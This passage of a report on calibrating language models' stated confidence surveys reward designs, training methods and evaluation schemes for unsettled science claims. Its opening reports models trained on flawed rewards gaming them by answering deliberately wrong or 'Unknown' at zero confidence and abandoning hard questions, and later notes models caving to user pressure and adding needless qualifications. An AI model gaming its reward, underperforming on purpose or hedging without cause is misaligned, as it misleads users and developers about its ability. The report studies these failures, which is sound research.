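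If the Brier penalty were the only training signal, a model would have a reason to give wrong answers deliberately. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, would have an expected penalty of 0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would have none. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models do learn to do this. A small model that they trained on the Brier or logarithmic score alone ended up giving almost no right answers. Some models trained on flawed rewards replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

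They also tried giving one point for a right answer but doubling the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is then *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is between 0 and 0.5. On one set of questions, the model was less accurate than when trained for correctness alone, falling from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. It had apparently learned to give up on questions it was likely to get wrong. Giving calibration more weight could therefore make a model less accurate.

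Tan and colleagues also prove that rewards like RLCR's are closely related to the quiz with announced penalties. If a model answers only when its confidence exceeds the threshold, and low thresholds occur more often than high ones, in the right proportions, its average score equals the RLCR reward.

Proper rewards are all highest on average when a model states the true probability, but they differ in which errors they punish more. A model that learns imperfectly will tend to err in the direction that is punished less. When Tan and colleagues used rewards that punished overconfidence more, the models were generally less overconfident. A developer could use such a reward to discourage overselling, at the risk of encouraging dismissal.

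Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that came with paragraphs of evidence. For some questions, the relevant paragraphs were missing. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and science.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
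|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the error was still 0.21, as large as the gap between stating 71% confidence and being right 50% of the time. Ordinary training for correctness made calibration on unfamiliar questions worse than it was before training.

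Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error on familiar questions from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without writing an analysis. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also reports that confidence training reduced overconfident errors without making the model's reasoning less accurate.

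### Models that nearly always say 90%

Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that a model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models the same mathematics questions ten times each. The models repeatedly stated the same few high confidence values, even when they were wrong, and gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers.

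A model that almost never reports 30% confidence has almost no chance to learn when 30% would be right, because the adjustment to each confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model already uses it. When Wang and colleagues trained one of the models with RLCR, its calibration error fell, but it got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It had only shifted between the few confidence values it already used often until its average confidence was about right. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

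Their solution, CalibSFT, is a round of ordinary training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. The confidence target for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 30% of the time, its right answers get a target of 65% and its wrong ones 15%, so the average target across all its answers is 30%. The researchers then pick equal numbers of examples for each target, so the model practises using the whole scale.

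This improved RLCR. On mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 and AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. On general questions, calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.18, which is still about twice the error on mathematics.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a model's confidence without having to sample each possible number. After the model answers, the method reads off the probability the model assigns to each confidence level from 0% to 100%. It calculates the Brier score for each level, averages the scores weighted by those probabilities, and trains the model to lower that average. In theory, the average is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the level closest to its true chance of being right.

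| Model | Average calibration error before | After ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.29 |

With ConfTuner, training no longer depends on which number the model happens to try. But it still makes only tiny adjustments to numbers to which the model assigns very low probability, which may be one reason Qwen improved so little. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes a related method, CREDO, which also reads confidence from the model's output probabilities, because models use only a handful of values when they write their confidence as a number.

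### From single answers to whole paragraphs

All these methods attach one number to one short answer. An explanation of the birds' compass makes several claims with different levels of support, and a reader has to infer the model's confidence in each one from the wording.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, therefore score the reader's forecasts instead of the model's. By their definition, a model's text is calibrated if people who read it go on to make calibrated predictions about related questions. Training has two stages:

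1. The model writes several paragraphs on the same subject. Another model combines them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and the first model learns to write paragraphs like it.
2. The model writes new paragraphs. A simulated reader uses each one to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.

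They trained Llama 2 7B in this way on trivia. Human readers, told to ignore what they already knew, made much better calibrated forecasts from its paragraphs than from those of a similar model trained only to be factual. Accuracy was similar or better. The advantage carried over to science exam and biomedical questions, though those tests used only simulated readers.

The approach has the right goal, because a hedge is useful only if readers understand it. But the first stage could make the model badly overconfident on an open question. If nine out of ten drafts included the claim that microtubules sustain quantum states in the brain, the model would learn to state it with 90% confidence, however weak the evidence. The second stage could correct this only if someone knew the answer. The style also needs work. One sample biography contains three percentages and several phrases such as "I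 believe" in seven sentences.

Tan and colleagues describe a later method in which the model gives each sentence its own confidence, and that confidence is scored according to whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct. This would suit an answer whose claims vary in how well they are supported, provided the judge could recognize that "Cry4a is the compass" has not yet been shown to be correct or incorrect.

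*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its answers. In the best-performing version, the model answers a question 20 times, and the share of answers with the same meaning serves as a first estimate of confidence. A formula fitted to questions with known answers corrects the estimate. The system then looks up five hedging expressions that readers would take to mean roughly that level of confidence, and another model works them into the answer.

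This version cut the calibration error of the wording by 45–59% when the researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same kind of question. The gains were usually smaller when they tested it on another kind. The "readers" were three language models that had also rated how confident each hedging expression sounds, so the test was partly circular, although the researchers did compare the models' ratings with human ones.

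The rewriting can choose a better hedge, but it can't describe the evidence behind a claim. For example, it could turn "Nuclear spin alters anaesthesia" into "Nuclear spin possibly alters anaesthesia", but it could not add that the evidence is one study of 80 mice.

### Feedback from a scored game

Some users can change a model's prompt but can't retrain it. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models play a game of 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. After each answer, the model saw whether it was right and how many points its stated confidence had earned. An answer at 90% confidence won 55 points if right and lost 87 if wrong. At 99%, it won 60 or lost 187. They then put the record of the game in front of every new question and told the model to think step by step.

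| Method | Average calibration error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.31 | 63.5% |
| Game record only | 0.28 | 62.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 0.17 | 77.8% |
| Both | 0.13 | 77.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the reasoning, which raised the models' accuracy closer to their already high confidence. The game helped less. For o3-mini, which already reasons before answering, the two together reduced the error only from 0.10 to 0.09. A record of past overconfidence may also be too general to help with open questions, since a model can learn from it to be less sure overall, but not which claims to be less sure about.

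### What to score when nobody knows the answer

All these methods need someone to mark answers during training, except the rewriting and the game record, which don't train the model. Nobody can mark answers about the Cry4a compass. Tan and colleagues leave it open whether a model that lacks information should say so with 100% confidence or guess with almost no confidence.

On an unsettled scientific question, a chatbot can both describe the evidence and estimate how probable the claim is. Developers can use an ordinary Brier score to train it on statements about the evidence, such as "Nobody has disabled Cry4a in a migratory bird", but that would not teach it how probable it is that these birds use Cry4a to sense magnetic fields.

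Developers can sometimes detect miscalibration without knowing which claims are true. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct a strong model using a weaker but better-calibrated one. If the strong model gives 90% to every claim in a set and the weaker one gives 60% to every claim in the same set, they can't both be calibrated, and the method adjusts the strong model's probabilities. But a developer would first need to know that the weaker model is better calibrated on frontier science, which again raises the problem of measuring calibration without answers.

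The other option is to score the model against a substitute for the truth, but each of the four main substitutes could teach it something other than judgement.

| Substitute | What it could score about the birds' compass | How a model could do well without weighing the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expert grades | Whether the model's grade for Cry4a matches that of a panel | Predict what panels say |
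| Claims settled after the training data ends | Whether a forecast about a future experiment came true | Assume that little will happen before the deadline |
| Replication results | Whether the radio-noise experiments work in another laboratory | Rely on the reputation of the journal or field |
| A careful evidence review | Whether the model reaches the reviewers' conclusions | Copy the reviewers' usual verdicts and phrases |

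**Expert grades** are available in large numbers, including thousands of graded sentences from the IPCC. If a developer replaces the outcome in the Brier formula with the experts' probabilities, the model gets its best score by stating the experts' average, whatever the truth is. This trains the model very well when the experts are right, but if they share a mistake, a model that notices it and answers accordingly gets a worse score. A model would also learn little about evidence if it could guess the grade from the wording, which provided most of the signal in the test of medical claims. Developers could reduce this problem by showing the model the studies, hiding who graded them, and including cases in which a panel later changed its mind.

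**Claims that are settled later** have real outcomes, so a proper scoring rule works as intended. The questions need careful wording. The forecasting prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) includes criteria for deciding the outcome, today's date and a closing date. For the compass, a suitable question might be whether, by the end of 2028, a peer-reviewed study will report that migratory birds without working Cry4a lost their magnetic sense. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) recounts that models were far worse than human experts at forecasting events in 2022 and later systems have narrowed the gap.

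Most bold results do not arrive on schedule. If only 5% of such questions end in "yes", a model that always says 5% gets an average Brier score of about 0.05, where 0 is perfect, without reading any papers. It would look well calibrated but be useless for comparing Cry4a with Orch OR. The question about Cry4a also combines two uncertainties, whether Cry4a is the sensor and whether anyone will have done the experiment by the deadline. Ibis0's training avoided the wait by hiding the results of finished experiments, but that doesn't work for an experiment nobody has run.

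**Replication results** are also real outcomes, and training on them makes a model less confident in the kinds of finding that tend to fail. Some of the cues it would learn, such as a small sample, are sound, but others, such as the journal's prestige, amount to deference. Replication also tests only a result, not its interpretation. If another laboratory repeated the anaesthesia experiment in rats and got the same result, a model should become more confident that microtubules matter for anaesthesia, but not more confident in Orch OR.

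**A careful evidence review** is the only substitute that can cover all eight claims now, and it can be used to score a model's reasons as well as its conclusion. It is also the easiest substitute to imitate. Lin and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model could be calibrated just by copying a calibrated person, without holding the same beliefs. A model trained on reviews might learn that reviewers usually write "promising but unproven" about quantum biology, and then write the same about a claim with no evidence at all. Training on pairs of reviews that differ in one important finding would make such imitation harder, because the right answer would change while the subject and style stayed the same.

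Developers should probably use the substitutes for different purposes. They can use settled claims and replications to teach a model how often claims with a given kind of support hold up, since only these allow them to compare its probabilities with what happened. They can use reviews to teach it to grade the evidence for claims that nobody can test yet, giving more credit for naming the right studies than for matching the review's verdict. Expert grades seem most useful as a warning. If the model disagrees strongly with a panel, developers should check its reasons but not automatically lower its score.

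### What developers ask of their models

Developers also write documents describing how their models should behave and use them in training. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells models to express uncertainty when that uncertainty would affect what the user does. It ranks answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking fits the penalties of a proper scoring rule fairly well, but it assumes that an answer will be either right or wrong. A different part of the document is more relevant to open topics. It tells models to describe the significant views and give each one attention according to its support.

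In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic asks its model Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Training on expert grades conflicts with these instructions, because a model scored on agreement with expert panels would lose points whenever it followed the instructions and disagreed with a panel.

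The rule is reasonable if a chatbot departs from an official position only when it can name evidence that the panel lacked or misread, and if it also tells the reader what the official position is. Without these conditions, a persuasive user could get a chatbot to abandon a sound consensus. The rule would make little difference for most of the eight claims, because no official body has graded them.

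The tests described earlier give only indirect evidence of whether the models follow these documents, because they were not designed to check that. Claude Fable 5 hardly deferred to users' beliefs in conversation, as the constitution would require, but it deferred more in writing tasks. GPT-6-astra added many ungrounded qualifications, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that ties hedging to what the user needs to know. Neither test measured whether the models had the right degree of confidence in unsettled scientific claims.

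## Measuring whether a model's confidence follows the evidence

To test whether a model is appropriately confident about unsettled claims, evaluators need claims that experts have graded, a way to measure how confident an answer sounds, and a score that penalises both overstatement and needless doubt. Researchers have tried most of these parts separately, but nobody appears to have combined them all for frontier science.

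### Choosing the claims

A useful test might contain 300 claims, with ten at each of five evidence grades in each of six fields. Each grade should have the same number of claims because otherwise a model can do well by always choosing the most common grade. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 19 models with up to 32 billion parameters could reproduce the confidence levels that experts had given 770 claims in US climate assessments. The experts had rated 415 of the claims "high" and only 13 "low". A model that always answered "high" would have been right 53.9% of the time, compared with 52.9% for Mistral-7B when it saw only the claims.

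For each claim, about ten specialists should read the same evidence and independently give a grade, a probability and their reasons. Evaluators should keep every grade, not just the most common one. If six specialists grade the evidence for the Cry4a compass *Moderate* and four grade it *Weak*, a model that answers *Weak* has not made a clear mistake.

The wording of a claim shouldn't give away its grade. In Tayebi Arasteh's collection of medical claims, almost all those graded "very low" came from one database of trial reports. In the top grade, every false claim came from a list of treatments that later trials had overturned. A model could get many of these right by recognising the style of the source. Pairs of claims with similar vocabulary but different support make this harder. Claims 3 and 8 could become:

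- "Quantum states in the protein Cry4a respond to magnetic fields in the test tube." (*Strong*)
- "Quantum states in the protein tubulin give rise to consciousness in the brain." (*Unsupported*)

A model that treats "quantum" as a sign of either bad or good science would get one of the two claims wrong, so evaluators should give credit only if the model gets both right. They would also need a well-supported claim about consciousness, such as "General anaesthetics abolish consciousness", so that the model can't rely on the word "consciousness" either.

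Trivial changes to a question can also change a model's answer. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), which includes an audit of the principles that 27 models favour, used 20 paraphrases of each scenario. The audit excluded Mistral Large, which wrote the paraphrases, so that no tested model would share its training. It also presented each pair of options in both orders and discarded answers that changed with the order. A confidence test should report how often answers change this way, because a model whose grade depends on the order of the options isn't following the evidence.

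### Neutral, hopeful and sceptical users

Each question should come from a neutral user, a hopeful one and a sceptical one. For claim 8, the hopeful user might add, "This would explain so much about my meditation," and the sceptic, "This sounds like nonsense to me." The model should express the same confidence to all three.

Koneru and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this design. Their users were neutral, asserted a wrong confidence level, questioned the right one, or said that other researchers disagreed with it. The researchers also varied how much of the climate assessment the model saw. These are two models' accuracy figures when the user appealed to other researchers:

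| What the model saw | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 4.3% | 26.9% |
| Claim and summary of the evidence | 38.1% | 16.6% |
| The same, plus research gaps | 35.8% | 11.7% |
| The same, plus the experts' explanation of their confidence | 58.6% | 47.3% |

The last row is the most worrying because the experts' explanation normally states the confidence level, so the models often gave way even though they had been given the answer. Gemma also did worse when given the research gaps without that explanation, perhaps because a list of unknowns made the user's doubts look reasonable. If so, a chatbot that lists a study's limitations should also say how strong the evidence is overall.

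A model can also seem steady because it gives the same answer whatever the claim. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model, scored 54.2% both with neutral users and with users who appealed to other researchers. Always answering "high" would have earned almost the same score, so the model's answers may not have depended on either the claims or the users.

The users who applied pressure in this experiment were always wrong, so a model could have passed by reflexively contradicting them. A better test would include hopeful users who ask about well-supported claims and sceptics who ask about refuted ones.

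### Why counting hedges fails

The simplest way to score the answers is to count how many are hedged. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, the Google DeepMind paper from November 2026, the researchers expect hedging on at least 67% of contested topics. An AI agent suggested topics on which GPT-4o-mini might answer without hedging, and the researchers tested each suggestion with 100 new questions. About 42 unhedged answers would show, at the usual 5% significance level, that the true rate of unhedged answers was above the test's limit of 33%.

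The paper's statistics are well suited to its main purpose, which was to prevent false alarms when an AI agent searches for patterns in another model's behaviour. They can show how often hedging words appear, but not whether the hedges were appropriate.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical list of hedges, including "may", "could", "probably", "likely" and "unclear". Its script matches whole words and ignores a hedge if a word such as "not" comes just before it. These are the results for five sentences:

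| Sentence | Hedges counted | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| "Birds may have a magnetic sense." | 1 | The evidence is strong, so the hedge is needless. |
| "Consciousness probably arises from quantum collapse." | 1 | "Probably" greatly overstates the evidence. |
| "Another laboratory could not reproduce the effect." | 1 | "Could" expresses no doubt here. |
| "Orch OR is very unlikely to be true." | 0 | "Unlikely" is a different word from "likely". |
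| "Nobody has shown that quantum states in microtubules change what a neuron does." | 0 | The sentence describes the missing evidence accurately. |

An audit based on this count would pass the first two sentences, which misrepresent the evidence, and flag the last two as overconfident, although they are reasonable. A longer word list would catch "unlikely" but wouldn't fix the underlying problem, because the right number of hedges depends on the claim.

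### Two models with the same average confidence

Comparing a model's probabilities with the experts' works much better. Suppose experts and two models assign these probabilities to five claims:

| Claim | Experts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Fourth | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Fifth | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

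Model A shrugs at everything, whereas Model B follows the experts but is a little too cautious at both ends. Their average confidence is the same, 0.50, and the experts' average is 0.49. Four other measures are more informative:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared gap from the experts | 0.135 | 0.005 |
| Slope against the experts' values | 0 | 0.86 |
| Average overstatement | 0.166 | 0.036 |
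| Average understatement | 0.156 | 0.026 |

The *mean squared gap* for Model A is (0.48² + 0.30² + 0² + 0.35² + 0.48²)/5, or about 0.135. This measure is like a Brier score, with the experts' probabilities in place of outcomes.

The *slope* comes from fitting a straight line that predicts the model's probabilities from the experts'. Model A's slope is 0 because its confidence never changes. When the experts' probability rises by 10 percentage points, Model B's rises by about 8.6. A slope above 1 would mean that a model exaggerates the differences between claims. A model that overrated every claim by the same amount would have a slope of exactly 1, so the slope alone can't show whether a model's probabilities match the experts'.

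*Average overstatement* is the sum of the gaps where the model's confidence is above the experts', divided by the number of claims. *Average understatement* is the same calculation for the gaps where it is below theirs. Subtracting one from the other gives 0.01 for both models, so the net error alone would make them look equally good and nearly perfect. Evaluators should set a separate limit for each kind of error. They should also count overstated sentences and ungrounded qualifications separately, because a developer could otherwise reduce one by training the model to produce more of the other.

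The mean squared gap is not very sensitive to errors near 0 and 1. If Model B gave the fifth claim 0.10 instead of 0.05, its score would worsen by only about 0.001, even though it would be roughly doubling the odds of a claim it already overrated. For claims such as Orch OR, evaluators should also compare the odds.

### Calibration error depends on the groups

If the test includes claims that researchers have since settled, evaluators can compare the model's confidence with the truth instead of with expert opinion. The usual measure is the calibration error, and the groups of claims it uses are called *bins*. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, give the standard formula, which amounts to

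calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |*a*ᵦ − *c*ᵦ|.

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of claims in a bin, *N* is the total number of claims, *a*ᵦ is the share of the bin's claims that are true, and *c*ᵦ is the model's average confidence across all claims in the bin.

The measured error depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose a model assigns 52% confidence to 50 claims, of which 20 are true, and 58% to another 50, of which 35 are true. In a single bin from 50% to 60%, the average confidence is 55% and 55 of the 100 claims are true, so the error is zero. If the evaluators split the bin at 55%, the model's confidence is 12 points too high in the lower bin and 12 points too low in the upper bin, so the error is 0.12.

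Narrow bins can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated because they contain too few claims. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to each of ten claims in a bin, the share that prove true will differ from 70% by about 11 points on average, through chance. Igoe and colleagues avoided fixed bins by using a smoothed estimate of how often claims prove true at each level of confidence. However, smoothing does not remove chance errors in a small test. No version of calibration error reliably detects a model like A, because calibration error does not measure discrimination.

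Igoe and colleagues also measured the slope of a model's changes in confidence, comparing the size of each update with how much the finding really changed the odds. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size, and a lower slope means the model overreacts. Evaluators could adapt this to open questions by showing experts and a model the same findings one at a time. After the study of xenon in 80 mice, they could add an imaginary repeat with 400 mice that found no difference between isotopes, then compare how far the experts and the model lower their estimates. This would directly test whether confidence follows the evidence, and recalling a memorised grade would be of little help to the model.

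### Scoring ordered grades

When a model gives a grade instead of a probability, some mistakes are worse than others. Calling an unsupported claim *Weak* is a smaller overstatement than calling it *Strong*. Koneru and colleagues used the *ranked probability score*, which takes this into account. With the five evidence grades in order from *Refuted* to *Strong*, it is

RPS = (*P*₁ − *E*₁)² + (*P*₂ − *E*₂)² + (*P*₃ − *E*₃)² + (*P*₄ − *E*₄)².

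*P*₁ is the probability the model gives to the lowest grade, *P*₂ the probability it gives to the two lowest together, and so on. Each *E* is 1 if the experts' grade is among those lowest grades and 0 if it isn't. A perfect answer scores 0. For a claim that experts grade *Unsupported*, the scores would be:

| Model's answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Certainly *Unsupported* | 0 |
| Half *Unsupported*, half *Weak* | 0.25 |
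| Certainly *Weak* | 1 |
| Certainly *Refuted* | 1 |
| Certainly *Strong* | 3 |

The score can also account for disagreement among the experts if each *E* is the share of experts who chose one of those grades. For the panel that split six to four between *Moderate* and *Weak*, a model certain of *Moderate* scores 0.16, one certain of *Weak* scores 0.36, and one that gives 60% to *Moderate* and 40% to *Weak* scores 0.

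*Weak* and *Refuted* have the same score in the table, although one is an overstatement and the other a dismissal. The evaluators therefore need to count the two kinds of error separately.

### Working out a probability from prose

Most chatbot answers contain neither a probability nor a grade, so somebody has to estimate how confident they sound. Terranova and colleagues collected ranges from native speakers. A range preserves the vagueness of a phrase such as "quite possibly", which a single number would hide.

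Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 single-number ratings of 10,000 sentences, then discarded those that were far from the typical rating for the sentence's intended level of confidence. This left 12,762 ratings, about a quarter. Some of the discarded ratings came from careless people, but others may have come from people who understood the sentences differently. The remaining ratings therefore make readers appear to agree more than they do.

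They used these ratings to test automatic methods. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5's estimates typically differed from the human average by about 14 points, and those of a small model trained on human ratings by about 7. Terranova and colleagues also found that the simplest method, looking up the most similar phrases that people had already rated, worked best. Its average error was 7.5 points, compared with 18.3 for a language model they had trained for the task.

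An error of 14 points is larger than any of the gaps between Model B and the experts. Random errors would average out over 300 claims, but consistent ones would not, so a test with GPT-5 as its judge might not show whether Model B was slightly too cautious or GPT-5 had misread it.

The judge's instructions also affect the scores. Yeh and colleagues told their judge to give a score near 100 to a sentence that firmly points out a lack of information. "Nobody knows whether Cry4a is the compass" would score close to 100 under that rule. That score sensibly reflects how sure the writer is that the question is open, but it would be badly wrong as the probability that Cry4a is the compass. Evaluators should ask for the two numbers separately.

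A judge's opinion of a claim can also affect how it interprets a hedge. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work in which this made language models' numbers unreliable. Yeh and colleagues told their judge to ignore outside knowledge of the subject, but that may not be enough. One check is to replace "Cry4a" with the name of an invented protein and see whether the judge's number changes.

### RIGOURATE and other model judges

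Some systems skip the probability and score overstatement directly. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, built one for machine learning papers:

1. Language models pick out the authors' own claims from the abstract and introduction.
2. They search the rest of the paper, including its tables and figures, for evidence that bears on each claim.
3. They score the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), first from the paper alone and then with each peer review.
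4. The researchers train a smaller model to find the evidence and another to predict the scores.

The system responds to wording in roughly the right way. James and colleagues took a claim about how a type of training affects a model's internal representations and reworded it several times without changing the evidence. A version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85 because the paper contained experiments but no proof, while one that called the effect "one of several dynamics" scored 0.1. Evaluators could test any judge this way, using sentences that range from "Cry4a responds to magnetic fields in the test tube" to "Cry4a is the compass of all migratory birds".

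Two PhD-level evaluators rated 30 claims to check the automatic scores against human judgement. Agreement between the scores and their ratings was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is below the 0.667 that Krippendorff recommended as a minimum even for tentative conclusions, though James and colleagues call it substantial, and 30 claims is a small sample. The best trained model's scores differed from the reference scores by an average of 0.15. Language models produced the reference scores, so this difference partly measures how well one model imitates others.

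Reading peer reviews raised the judges' overstatement scores slightly, by an average of 0.028. A judge that reads only criticism may therefore find more overstatement than one that reads only the paper. The best possible score is also 0, so a claim that understates its evidence scores the same as an accurate one.

A vague scoring guide creates another problem. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a model judge has to settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous criterion, which hides legitimate disagreement about what it means. For example, one expert might think "Birds navigate by quantum effects" overstates the evidence because the quantum compass is unproven, while another might accept it as shorthand for the leading hypothesis. A judge that always takes the first view will be consistent, but that doesn't show the second expert is wrong.

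Discarding the answers a model judge is unsure about makes the judge look more reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a model judge that compared stories agreed with people 92.8% of the time when it reported the highest confidence, and about as often as expected by chance when it reported low confidence. But keeping only the confident judgements would favour easier cases, and in a test of frontier science it could remove most of the claims in the middle grades. People should score the answers the judge is unsure about instead.

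### Asking readers what they believe

The most direct test is whether an answer leaves its readers with beliefs that fit the evidence. Band and colleagues defined calibrated writing in terms of its readers' forecasts, but they scored those forecasts against known answers. For open claims, evaluators can compare readers with the experts instead:

1. Readers say how probable they think each of several claims is, from 0% to 100%.
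2. The evaluators randomly give them one model's answers, another model's answers or a text on an unrelated subject.
3. The readers estimate the probabilities again. They also say how probable they think the answer made each claim, and whether scientists have settled it.
4. The evaluators measure how far each reader was from the experts before and after.

If most experts put the probability that birds sense magnetic fields with the protein Cry4a between 30% and 70%, a reader who moves from 90% to 65% after reading an explanation has learned something, and one who moves from 50% to 10% has been misled. Evaluators should compare each reader's change with the experts' range before averaging, because a group split evenly between 0% and 100% averages 50% and would seem to agree with the experts.

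*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) used a similar before-and-after design with 304 people in the United States. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Highly confident answers also shifted beliefs, but fewer people changed sides. Some people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood it. Evaluators therefore need the third step, which asks readers what they understood from the answer, to distinguish a reader who rejected the answer from one who misread it.

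Wu and colleagues wanted people to take a side, so their slider could not be set to 50%. That restriction would not suit open scientific questions such as the Cry4a compass, for which 50% is one of the best answers a reader could give.

A large change in belief is not a success in itself. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, while *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows that they can also increase it. Both studies measured belief before and immediately after the conversation. The second also told participants the truth and then measured their belief again. Evaluators should do the same if they show anyone a deliberately misleading answer about science. Ideally, they would also ask again a few weeks later, since readers may remember the claim and forget the caveat.

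Simulated readers would be much cheaper, but they may react differently from people. In Guan's experiment with an expert who admitted ignorance, the simulated participants started with about the same confidence as the real ones and diverged only after the expert's admission. Their answers hardly changed when Guan simply asked the question twice, so the expert's words caused the difference. A developer who checked only the starting beliefs would have thought the simulation was accurate.

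### How many readers and claims

Suppose one model's answers leave readers an average of 5 percentage points closer to the experts than another's, and the readers' distances from the experts have a standard deviation of 25 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of readers needed in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25²/5² ≈ 392.

That makes nearly 800 readers in total. Both the 5 and the 25 are guesses, which a pilot study should replace.

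| Difference between the models | Readers in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | About 100 |
| 5 points | About 390 |
| 3 points | About 1,090 |

Taking account of readers' earlier beliefs reduces these numbers. If the distances before and after have a correlation of 0.6, about 250 readers in each group would be enough to detect a 5-point difference. But detecting a 5-point difference between how much hopeful and sceptical readers benefit would require more than 3,000 readers, about four times as many as the basic comparison.

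Adding readers cannot make up for too few claims. A thousand people who read about five claims can show how well a model explains those five, but not how well it explains science in general. If one model overstates 20% of claims and another 30%, evaluators would need about 290 claims per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so 300 is a sensible size for the test. Using the same claims for both models would usually make the comparison more precise.

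### Leaked answers, expert mistakes and new evidence

Once a test is public, its claims and grades can end up in the training data of later models, which could then repeat the grades without weighing the evidence. A model with web search could also look up the grades, as probably happened with the IPCC statements. Evaluators should keep some claims private and regularly write new ones.

They can also look for signs of memorisation by asking for each grade with and without the evidence, as Koneru and colleagues did. If a model does just as well when it sees only the claim, it either knew the subject or had seen the answer. Changing an important result, as in the imaginary repeat of the xenon study, helps distinguish these explanations, because a model that understands the subject should change its grade and one that memorised the answer probably won't.

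Experts' grades are sometimes wrong. Tayebi Arasteh's collection includes 395 medical practices that were once standard but that randomised trials later overturned. A model that had given one of these practices a low probability of working before the trial would have lost marks, even though it was right. When a model's probability is far from the panel's, the evaluators should show the model's reasons to other experts without identifying the source. If those experts find the reasons convincing, the panel should reconsider the claim. Once a claim is settled, the evaluators can use the Brier score to compare the panel's probability with the model's.

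The panel should also regrade claims when important evidence arrives, and review all of them at least once a year. In 2021 it might have given a grade of *Moderate* to the claim that robin Cry4a is far more sensitive to magnetic fields than the chicken's protein, but the chicken experiments published in 2025 would have lowered that grade. The panel should date every grade so that evaluators can score a model without web search against what experts thought when its training data ended, and a model with web search against what they think now.
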